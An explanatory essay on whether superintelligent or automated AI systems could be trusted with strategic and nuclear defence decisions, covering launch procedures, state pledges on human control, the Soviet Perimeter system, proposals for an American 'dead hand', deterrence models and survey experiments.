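# Superintelligence, strategic defence decisions and existential threats

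## Which decisions are at issue and who makes them today

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, including strategy. No such system exists, but people already disagree about what one should have the power to do. The hardest case is defence, where the question is whether a state could trust it to make or steer decisions about nuclear weapons. People also disagree about whether superintelligence would protect humanity from existential risks, as some who expect it hope. These are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear weapons are relevant to both disagreements because states hold them for defence and a large enough nuclear war might itself be an existential catastrophe.

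In 2026, the Trump administration uses "superintelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general. In a 30 September speech reported in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed "superintelligence" among the things that have already made precise strikes cheap. He was talking about technology on today's battlefields.

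A strategic defence decision is one that may determine whether a state survives or great powers go to war, such as whether to use nuclear weapons, whether to begin a major attack, or whether a warning of incoming missiles is real. Picking a target for a single drone is usually not such a decision, although governments wrote most of their rules on military AI with weapons of that kind in mind. Delegating a decision to an AI system means giving it the authority to decide, not just asking it for analysis or advice. Meaningful human control requires a person with the time, information and authority to refuse what the system proposes, so an officer who has full authority but only forty seconds and one screen has little control.

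Nuclear strategy relies on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. To deter a nuclear-armed opponent, a state needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines provide most of this capability because an attacker can't easily find them. Missiles in fixed silos are much more exposed, and a government that fears losing them has a reason to fire before the enemy's warheads land. This makes early warning (the satellites, radars and software that detect a possible missile attack) very important, and it can leave little time for a decision.

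### How a nuclear launch decision works

The American procedure is the best documented, though its details are secret. Public estimates of its timing draw a good deal on the work of Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades. The times below are rough estimates for an attack by Russian land-based missiles, which take about 30 minutes to reach the United States.

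| Stage | What happens | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared satellites register the heat of the rocket motors; ground radars pick up the missiles later in their flight | About 1 minute for satellites, 10 minutes or more for radars |
| Assessment | Duty crews check the sensors and report how confident they are that an attack is under way | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Conference | Officers bring the president and senior advisers onto a call and set out the options; the president decides | 6 to 10 minutes at best |
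| Order | The president proves his identity with a code, and a command centre sends a short coded message to the launch crews | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Execution | Crews check the message against codes in their safes, then unlock and fire the missiles | 1 to 2 minutes for silos, about 15 for submarines |

The stages overlap, and the conference can begin before the radars have confirmed anything. It has only the time left over from the other stages. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide. Missiles launched from a submarine near the coast may arrive in only 10 to 15 minutes, which could leave the president almost no time.

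The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Neither the defence secretary nor the generals on the conference call can veto the order, though officers have a duty to refuse an illegal one. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

The time limit is partly a choice, though, because it applies only to a president who wants to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed. A president who is willing to lose them can wait to see whether any warheads explode and still retaliate from submarines. A president can also order a nuclear strike without any warning of attack, for example during a conventional war, and might then deliberate for hours or days. The claim that a machine would decide more wisely is therefore relevant to all these cases, but the claim that only a machine could decide fast enough is relevant only when a state plans to launch on warning.

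Other nuclear-armed states assign authority over nuclear use differently and publish less about it. The prime minister holds it in Britain and the president in Russia, where the defence minister and the chief of the general staff are also linked to the command system.

### Four levels of machine involvement

"Using AI in nuclear command" can mean several quite different things. It helps to separate four levels:

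1. The system analyses. It filters sensor data or summarises intelligence, and people draw the conclusions.
2. The system recommends. It proposes a judgement or a course of action, and nothing happens until a person approves it.
3. The system acts unless a person stops it.
4. The system acts alone.

Military writers tend to describe the human as "in the loop" at the first two levels, "on the loop" at the third, where delegation begins, and "out of the loop" at the fourth.

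As far as public evidence shows, nuclear early warning is at the first level. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the American systems as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting its reports. Current projects would extend this use of software but keep it at the first level. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks by judging from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, plans software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi adds that a system could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles,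 or monitor the sensors for malfunctions, which have caused several nuclear false alarms.

All of this serves detection. Agahi considers assessment harder to hand over, because AI systems may not understand the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat. Present systems may well have that weakness, but it does not follow that a superintelligence would.

The second level is already common in conventional war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites it as an example of the danger of acting on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Until it is clear what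 part the software played, the strike is weak evidence about AI itself.

Ship defences such as the American Phalanx gun are at the third level. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx can detect and fire at incoming missiles while a sailor watches. Some loitering munitions are at the fourth level. They circle over an area and dive on any enemy radar they detect. These weapons decide in seconds whether to attack a limited class of targets, and a state's survival seldom depends on any one of those decisions.

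American doctrine is moving up the scale, at least on paper. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the Pentagon approved new targeting principles in April 2026 but did not release them to the public. The principles describe a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is a move from the second level to the third. The document says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine is about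 the future. The document concerns targeting in general, and nothing in the report suggests that it gives AI control over nuclear launch.

No nuclear-armed state has publicly placed nuclear launch at the third or fourth level. The nearest known case is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built so that it could still retaliate if an attack killed its leaders.

The second and third levels of the scale are less distinct than they look. A president with six minutes and a single recommendation has the formal power to refuse it, but might have no independent grounds for doing so. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also makes refusal less likely. A government could therefore keep the letter of a promise to leave launch decisions to humans, even if software determined most of what the human decision-maker knew.

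### What states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying words, that people will keep control over any use of their nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, though Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that, even with these promises, AI models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the people who decide.

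The promises differ in how much they cover. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed themselves to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" includes the assessment and advice that come before a decision. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves out warning and analysis. It was the first time the American and Chinese leaders had taken this position together, but the statement was political and included no means of verification.

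In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted by a large majority Resolution 80/23, on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. The resolution is not binding. The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, were among the few states that voted against it, although both accept human control as national policy. Their votes suggest that they prefer to define their own restraint rather than have other states do so.

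The newest commitment is also the vaguest. On 20 November 2026, after President Donald Trump had met Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

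This appears to go further than the Lima statement because it covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since a person who watches a system at the third level, with a button to stop it, is involved. Bessent also did not define "major". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

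The agreement also does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's version but does not mention military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

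Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a written declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it does not mention AI. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short articles. The last repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration contains no arms-control commitment or timetable. Putin acknowledged, in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

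The declaration came after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. China has resisted joining a successor because its arsenal of more than 600 warheads is far smaller than the 5,000 or more that each of the other two is thought to hold, according to an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Any agreement on AI in nuclear command would therefore have to work without the inspections and data exchanges that arms-control treaties used to provide. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

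### American rules and plans

In the United States, the main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons. It does not require a person to approve each attack. Because it covers weapon systems, software that only analyses warnings or advises a commander falls largely outside it. The directive is departmental policy, so the department can rewrite it.

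Its central phrase has also lacked a clear definition (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg story republished in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The memorandum directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and requires their systems to be reliable and controllable. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, Biden's order on the subject, and its associated guidance. The framework that accompanied Biden's order had forbidden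 agencies to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. Unless the new policy restates that ban, the clearest American rule on the question is gone. Congress did include a statement of policy in the defence act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

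Congress may go further. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the next defence authorization act that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". For autonomous weapons and other military AI, the draft would require means of human supervision and intervention, a way to return to manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association points out two weaknesses. The draft would still allow AI to help with nuclear targeting, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban, and it relies on a Pentagon testing office whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

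None of this was law by mid-November. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes an act that was still under negotiation and linked to disputes over military spending and Iran.

The Pentagon is building a new command to scale up autonomous and robotic systems across the services. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, in a speech on 30 September. It would become the twelfth US combatant command and the first new one since Space Command in 2019. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the systems will be tested in exercises and, where possible, in combat. Each service will set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

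The Pentagon aims to launch an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress, according to Weeks (2026), in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, an article on the advocacy site Antiwar.com. An interim effort, Project Agincourt, is meant to prepare for the launch. The command's announced mission is drones and robotics, with no stated role in nuclear command. If the plan goes ahead, it is more likely to affect strategic decisions indirectly, by speeding up conventional fighting and leaving leaders less time to decide whether to escalate.

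## The case for automatic nuclear retaliation

The strongest argument for letting a machine launch nuclear weapons is that it would make the threat of retaliation more credible, which doesn't require the machine to have good judgement. The threat deters only if the attacker believes it, and an attacker has two reasons to doubt that a human leader would retaliate. The first strike might kill the leader or cut communications with the forces before any order goes out. A leader who survives might also see no point in retaliating, since it would kill millions of people without saving those already dead and could bring on another strike. A machine that fires under fixed conditions would retaliate regardless of these consequences, and it would survive the first strike if its builders protected it well enough.

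### Commitment and the doomsday machine

The theory behind this argument comes largely from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he points out that nobody thought Churchill had rechecked his calculations before promising that the British would fight on the beaches. People expect a country to defend its own soil. Britain's declaration of war over Poland was a matter of policy, which governments sometimes change when the time comes to act. Threatening nuclear war on behalf of an ally is closer to the Polish case, and it is hard to keep such a threat from sounding like a bluff.

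Schelling's answer was commitment, in which a state makes its threat believable by giving up some of its freedom to back down. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, as long as the other driver sees it happen and can still steer.

Most commitments leave people some choice. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) discusses "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state takes steps that might lead to nuclear war without promising to start one. An automatic launcher, which Schelling called a "little black box", leaves its owner less choice. According to an article on the national security website War on the Rocks, the reasoning behind such a device is that an enemy who knows exactly which acts will set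 it off has less reason to test the owner's intentions in a long crisis.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a doomsday machine, a computer that would destroy all human life if its sensors detected, for example, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn thought it would deter better than any real weapon, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill too many people. A system that fires ordinary missiles at the attacker would be far less destructive, but Kahn's objection still applies in a weaker form, because a failure could kill many people however well the system deters.

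### How the Soviet system worked

The nearest real equivalent was the Soviet Perimeter system. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), a collection from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces it to the early 1980s, when the United States was building up its forces and Reagan proposed a missile defence system. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them and destroy most of their missiles, and that the new defences would then stop the few launched in retaliation. They brought Perimeter into service in 1985 in response.

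Accounts of the system differ, even about its name. SIPRI uses "Dead Hand" for the whole arrangement and "Perimeter" for the rockets that would broadcast launch orders if other communications failed, but many writers treat the names as interchangeable. Combining SIPRI's account with that of Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, the sequence was roughly this:

1. The leadership activated the system with a preliminary command, presumably during a crisis.
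2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found any, the system checked whether its communication links to the leadership still worked. If they did, the decision stayed with the leaders.
4. If the links were dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too and passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.
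5. If the officer went ahead, the rockets took off and transmitted launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces.

A human therefore remained at the fourth step. The journalist David Hoffman reports in his history *The Dead Hand* that Soviet planners considered a version without people and rejected it. The officer would still have had little control. He would have had the authority to refuse, but he might have known only that nuclear weapons had hit his country and that nobody in Moscow was answering.

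The trigger matters as much as the officer. The system required evidence of explosions, so a faulty report of missiles in flight could not have set it off alone. Soviet leaders also had less need to launch on an uncertain warning if retaliation would follow even after their deaths. This seems to me the most attractive feature of the design, because it used automation to give people more time to decide.

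 Colonel General Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They worried about what they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles might also destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected them.

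Under their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the response that fitted it and order the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming attack. They also describe three alternatives:

- building forces that could survive a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways
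- striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent
- placing American missiles close to Russia and China, so that both sides have equally little time and a reason to negotiate

They say that the choice among these options is not their main concern, so the article is more tentative than its title.

Their 2024 sequel, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, makes the case more firmly and in more detail. Soon after an election, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the analysis of warnings and remind the president of the response chosen earlier. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and itself authorise the chosen response. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary.

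Lowther and McGiffin believe that this avoids giving AI the authority to decide, because the president has already decided. That is hard to accept for the automatic mode, because the software would still have to judge whether the kind of attack the president had planned for had occurred. In a false alarm, that judgement is wrong. Their system would also respond to weapons in flight, so it would lose the protection that Perimeter got from waiting for explosions.

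### When automatic retaliation would pay

A simple model shows how much certainty deterrence needs. Suppose an attacker gains G from a strike that goes unpunished and loses L if the victim retaliates. Let p be the chance of retaliation as the attacker sees it. The expected value of striking is then

(1 − p)G − pL

which is negative when p is greater than G/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 90, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. An attacker who sees more than a 10% chance of retaliation does better by holding back.

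Nuclear retaliation is so destructive that even a doubtful threat of it may deter an attacker, which weakens the case for automation. If the attacker already puts the chance of retaliation at 60%, and that is enough to deter it, a machine that raises the chance to 99% makes no difference in this model. Automation helps only when the attacker's estimate would otherwise fall below the threshold for deterrence.

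The threshold can rise in a crisis, though. The calculation above assumes that an attacker loses nothing by waiting. If it instead expects to lose 40 by waiting, perhaps because it fears that the other side is about to strike, it will wait only if attacking looks worse than −40. The threshold then rises to (10 + 40)/100, or 50%, and a threat that is ample in peacetime might fail. The model also assumes that the attacker calculates calmly, which is least likely in a crisis.

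Then there is the cost. Let b be the amount by which automation reduces the yearly chance of an attack, and H the harm an attack would do. Let a be the yearly chance of an accidental launch that automation adds, and K the harm of such a launch. Automation pays only if

b × H > a × K

An accidental launch at a nuclear-armed state could start a full nuclear war, so H and K may be of similar size. If they are, the machine has to prevent attacks more often than it launches by accident. For example, if the yearly chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 and automation halves it, b is 1 in 2,000, and the added accident rate has to be lower than that. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But automation can't prevent more attacks than would otherwise have happened, so the rarer attacks are, the more reliable the machine has to be. Past false alarms suggest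 that this would be hard to achieve.

The inequality also somewhat favours automation, because it leaves out the deaths caused when an attack comes anyway and the machine retaliates where a surviving leader would have chosen not to.

### An experiment on automated threats

Whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable is partly an empirical question. No state has openly tried it, so Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030 after the war in Ukraine has ended, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

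In one version, Putin keeps the final decision, while in the other he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated one the system is switched on.

Members of the public each read one of these versions. For the second public sample, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order, also without that sentence. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

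| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing it | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
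| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Respondents in both public samples found the automated threat more credible, but only those in the first clearly became less willing to defy it. The MPs became more willing to back down without finding the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. In either case, automation would help the state issuing the threat, but not quite through the mechanism that commitment theory describes.

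In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a shorter article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that the experiment showed automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That summary fits the first public sample better than the MPs, who are closest to the people who would decide. Even the MPs were answering questions about a hypothetical crisis in which they knew that the machine was on, and a real government could not be sure of that.

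The scenario also shows why automation could help an aggressor. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to retaliate for a nuclear attack, whereas the imaginary Russian system protects a conquest by threatening nuclear retaliation against anyone who defends the victim with conventional weapons. Such a threat is ordinarily hard to believe, because Russia would be risking its own destruction to keep Estonia. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that nuclear blackmail fails for this reason. Sceptics of nuclear coercion point to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and India refused to accept the result despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

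If automation makes threats more believable, it weakens this obstacle to blackmail. The aggressor might also face less backlash than one would expect. In the first public sample, the automated threat did not significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to British nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that states should not adopt such systems but should prepare for adversaries who might.

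### Objections and replies

Submarines may already provide the certainty of retaliation that a dead hand is meant to supply. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to Lowther and McGiffin, notes that some American missile submarines are always at sea. He adds that a president could send them out with letters of last resort, like those on British submarines, in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Such letters deal with the danger of a dead or unreachable leader and leave the decision with people.

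O'Brien also doubts that the new Russian weapons have changed much. The Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but not the command centre in Nebraska. The danger from cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington is real but has existed for decades.

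Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replies that surviving weapons are not enough if communications fail. Cyber operations, electromagnetic pulses and stealthy missiles might cut the links before an order gets through. This is a serious point, but it supports better communications or letters of last resort at least as strongly as it supports automatic launch. A viewpoint article in the journal of the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited body, suggests that a secure second strike may be the only viable answer even for Europe, where hypersonic weapons could arrive very quickly, because a state could then ride out the first attack (JAPCC, 2024). The United States seems to have little need for automatic retaliation unless new sensors make submarines easy to find.

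A state with a small, land-based arsenal has a better case for automatic retaliation. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, expects automation to appeal most to authoritarian governments that fear a coup or doubt their arsenals would survive an attack, because it would let them keep control within a small circle. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law already calls for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers its command system, though it does not specify that a machine would order one.

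Another problem is that a retaliation system can deter only an adversary who knows about it. Moscow did not announce Perimeter, and it became widely known in the West only in the 1990s. It may have reassured Soviet leaders, but it could hardly deter an American president who had never heard of it. Lowther and McGiffin address this objection by having the president tell the adversary when their proposed system goes into automatic mode.

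The adversary would still have to believe the announcement. Unlike a thrown steering wheel, software is not visible, and a president who can switch the system on can presumably switch it off again. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a state could demonstrate the system or stake its reputation on public statements. They also think partial belief could be enough, which fits the deterrence condition when the threshold is low. However, too convincing a demonstration might teach the adversary how to fool the sensors.

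The most serious objection is that both rivals might automate. In a game of chicken, giving up the steering wheel works when the other driver can still swerve, but if both drivers do it, they crash. If both sides had systems that respond to missiles in flight, a false alarm on one side would lead to a real launch, which the other side's system would correctly detect and answer. Human leaders might hold back after a single unexplained launch while they found out what had happened. An automated system would not, so a rival's automation raises K, the harm done by each accident.

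Lowther and McGiffin's main safeguard is to have several algorithms of different design check each function, with a human stepping in unless they all agree. Lowther adds that people also make mistakes under stress, and that layers of protection have prevented nuclear disasters without requiring any individual to be perfect. He is right to compare the system with fallible people, but different algorithms can still share a faulty sensor or the same gap in their training data, and there are no data from real nuclear attacks to train them on. O'Brien also expects an enemy to feed the sensors false information before a war and destroy many of them once it begins. A system that stops for human help whenever its information is unclear would be safer, but it would then lose the speed it was built to provide.

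### Whether the argument extends to superintelligence

The case for automatic retaliation depends on a machine that retaliates predictably, and a superintelligence might do so less reliably than a simple program. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, writes that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". That is true of a program that follows a fixed rule. A superintelligence with the authority to decide and the goal of protecting people would, like a surviving president, have to consider whether to retaliate after an attack, when doing so may save nobody. An attacker who expected this reasoning might fear the superintelligence less than a program that follows a fixed rule.

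A superintelligence's designers could forbid it to reconsider, but then its intelligence would help only with detecting the attack and choosing targets. A defender of delegation could reply that a superintelligence might see the value of keeping its commitments and might find a way to prove to an adversary that it would keep them. This is possible, but much more speculative than the claim about simple machines. Lowther and McGiffin do not argue this, and in their 2024 War on the Rocks article they oppose using general AI in nuclear command and propose narrow algorithms that carry out choices the president has already made.

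## The case that AI would judge better than leaders under pressure

Automatic retaliation requires only a predictable machine, but another case for delegation depends on a superintelligence having good judgement. Proponents argue that critics wrongly compare AI with an ideal decision-maker, when the alternative is a president who has just woken up, frightened and badly informed, with a few minutes to decide. To improve on that president, an AI system would only need to make fewer catastrophic mistakes.

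### How leaders misread each other

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of such mistakes in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Leaders tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe. They see a rival's behaviour as more centrally planned than it is, mistaking accident or confusion for design. They also know their own intentions are defensive and assume the rival knows this too, so they read its precautions as aggression.

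Leaders made most of these mistakes in the crisis of July 1914. German leaders backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, believing that Russia would probably give way and hoping that Britain would stay out. Russian leaders thought that mobilising part of their army would restrain Austria-Hungary, but Berlin saw preparations for a general war. When the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned on 29 July that Britain might not stand aside, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, tried too late to hold Vienna back. On 1 August the Kaiser misunderstood a report from London, concluded that Britain would be neutral, and wanted to send the whole army east. His chief of staff, close to despair, told him that this was impossible. Some historians believe that German leaders wanted the war, in which case misreading explains less of why it began.

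A superintelligence would not get tired, and it could consider several explanations of a rival's behaviour at once. In 1914, it might have worked out how a mobilisation order in St Petersburg would look from Berlin. But Robert Jervis pointed out that people have to interpret ambiguous evidence using what they already believe, and that this is often sensible. A machine would have to do the same, and could misread a rival if it started from bad assumptions.

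The Soviet Union's experience with a much simpler system is discouraging. Johnson's Modern War Institute article describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to warn of a surprise American nuclear attack. Its data were often biased, and its output increased the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. Although the program felt no fear, its inputs reflected the fears of the people who chose them. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could likewise amplify leaders' blind spots and flood them with information in a crisis. A superintelligence might notice that its data were biased, which VRYAN could not do.

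### Arkin's argument from the battlefield

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument that machines could fight more lawfully than people, notably in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A robot need not put its own survival first, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. It feels no anger or wish for revenge. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check planned attacks against the laws of war and block any that broke them.

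Another of his examples, closer to early warning, is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew, who expected an attack, reported that it was descending towards them. Investigators blamed stress and what they called scenario fulfilment, the tendency to bend evidence to fit an expected story. A machine that acted on the recorded data might have held fire.

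Only part of this carries over to strategy. Arkin's robots would apply existing rules to situations that recur, but there are no comparable rules for when a state should risk nuclear war. A robot can also risk waiting because it is replaceable, unlike a state's cities. The nearest strategic equivalent is to ride out a first strike, which a president can do without AI. Fear is also less clearly a fault in a head of government than in a soldier. It can cause a hasty launch, but fear of nuclear war is also one of the main reasons leaders avoid it.

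### Why rational states fight

Even if AI removed panic and prejudice altogether, wars might still happen, because rational states can fight too. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two states would fight when the costs of war mean they should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer.

Let the disputed stake be worth 1, let p be the chance that state A would win a war, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B. A expects p − a from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − b. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share is between

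p − a and p + b

Fearon's example is a dispute over $100 in which war costs each side $20 and each has an even chance of winning everything. Each expects $30 from war (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives both sides more than $30 is better for both. The range of such splits widens as the cost of war rises, and between nuclear powers it should be very wide. Fearon finds three explanations for why rational states might still fail to agree on a split: private information, inability to commit, and stakes that can't be divided.

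Conflicting estimates of who would win can eliminate the bargaining range. If both sides are certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 satisfies both. Sometimes they disagree because war is complicated and analysts reason differently from the same facts. A very capable AI could reduce that kind of disagreement. But states also disagree because they hide facts and lie about them. Russian leaders underrated Japan before the war of 1904, and the historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, suggests that Japanese military secrecy may have been one reason. In July 1914 there was deceit as well as confusion. Luigi Albertini, another of Fearon's sources, concluded that Bethmann was trying to "throw dust in the eyes of Grey" so that Britain would blame Russia and stay neutral.

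Private information can make it rational to risk war. Powell (2006) describes the trade-off: a larger offer is more likely to keep the peace, but it costs more. In the $100 dispute, suppose the opponent will settle for $10 if it dreads war but insists on $40 if it is resolute, and the state making the offer can't tell which. Offering $40 guarantees peace and leaves $60. Offering $10 leaves $90 if the opponent accepts, and a war worth $30 if it refuses. If there is a 30% chance that the opponent is resolute, the low offer is worth

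0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72

which is more than 60. A calm and rational government would therefore accept a 30% chance of war.

An AI that could tell the two kinds of opponent apart would remove that danger. It might do so through better intelligence, or both governments might share their secrets with a trusted system that would reveal only a proposed settlement. But if the system relied on what the governments told it, each would have a reason to lie. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary and self-financing procedure can ensure that a buyer and a seller with private information make every deal that would benefit both. So the system would have to inspect for itself, and the things it most needed to see, such as submarine positions, are those that states guard most closely.

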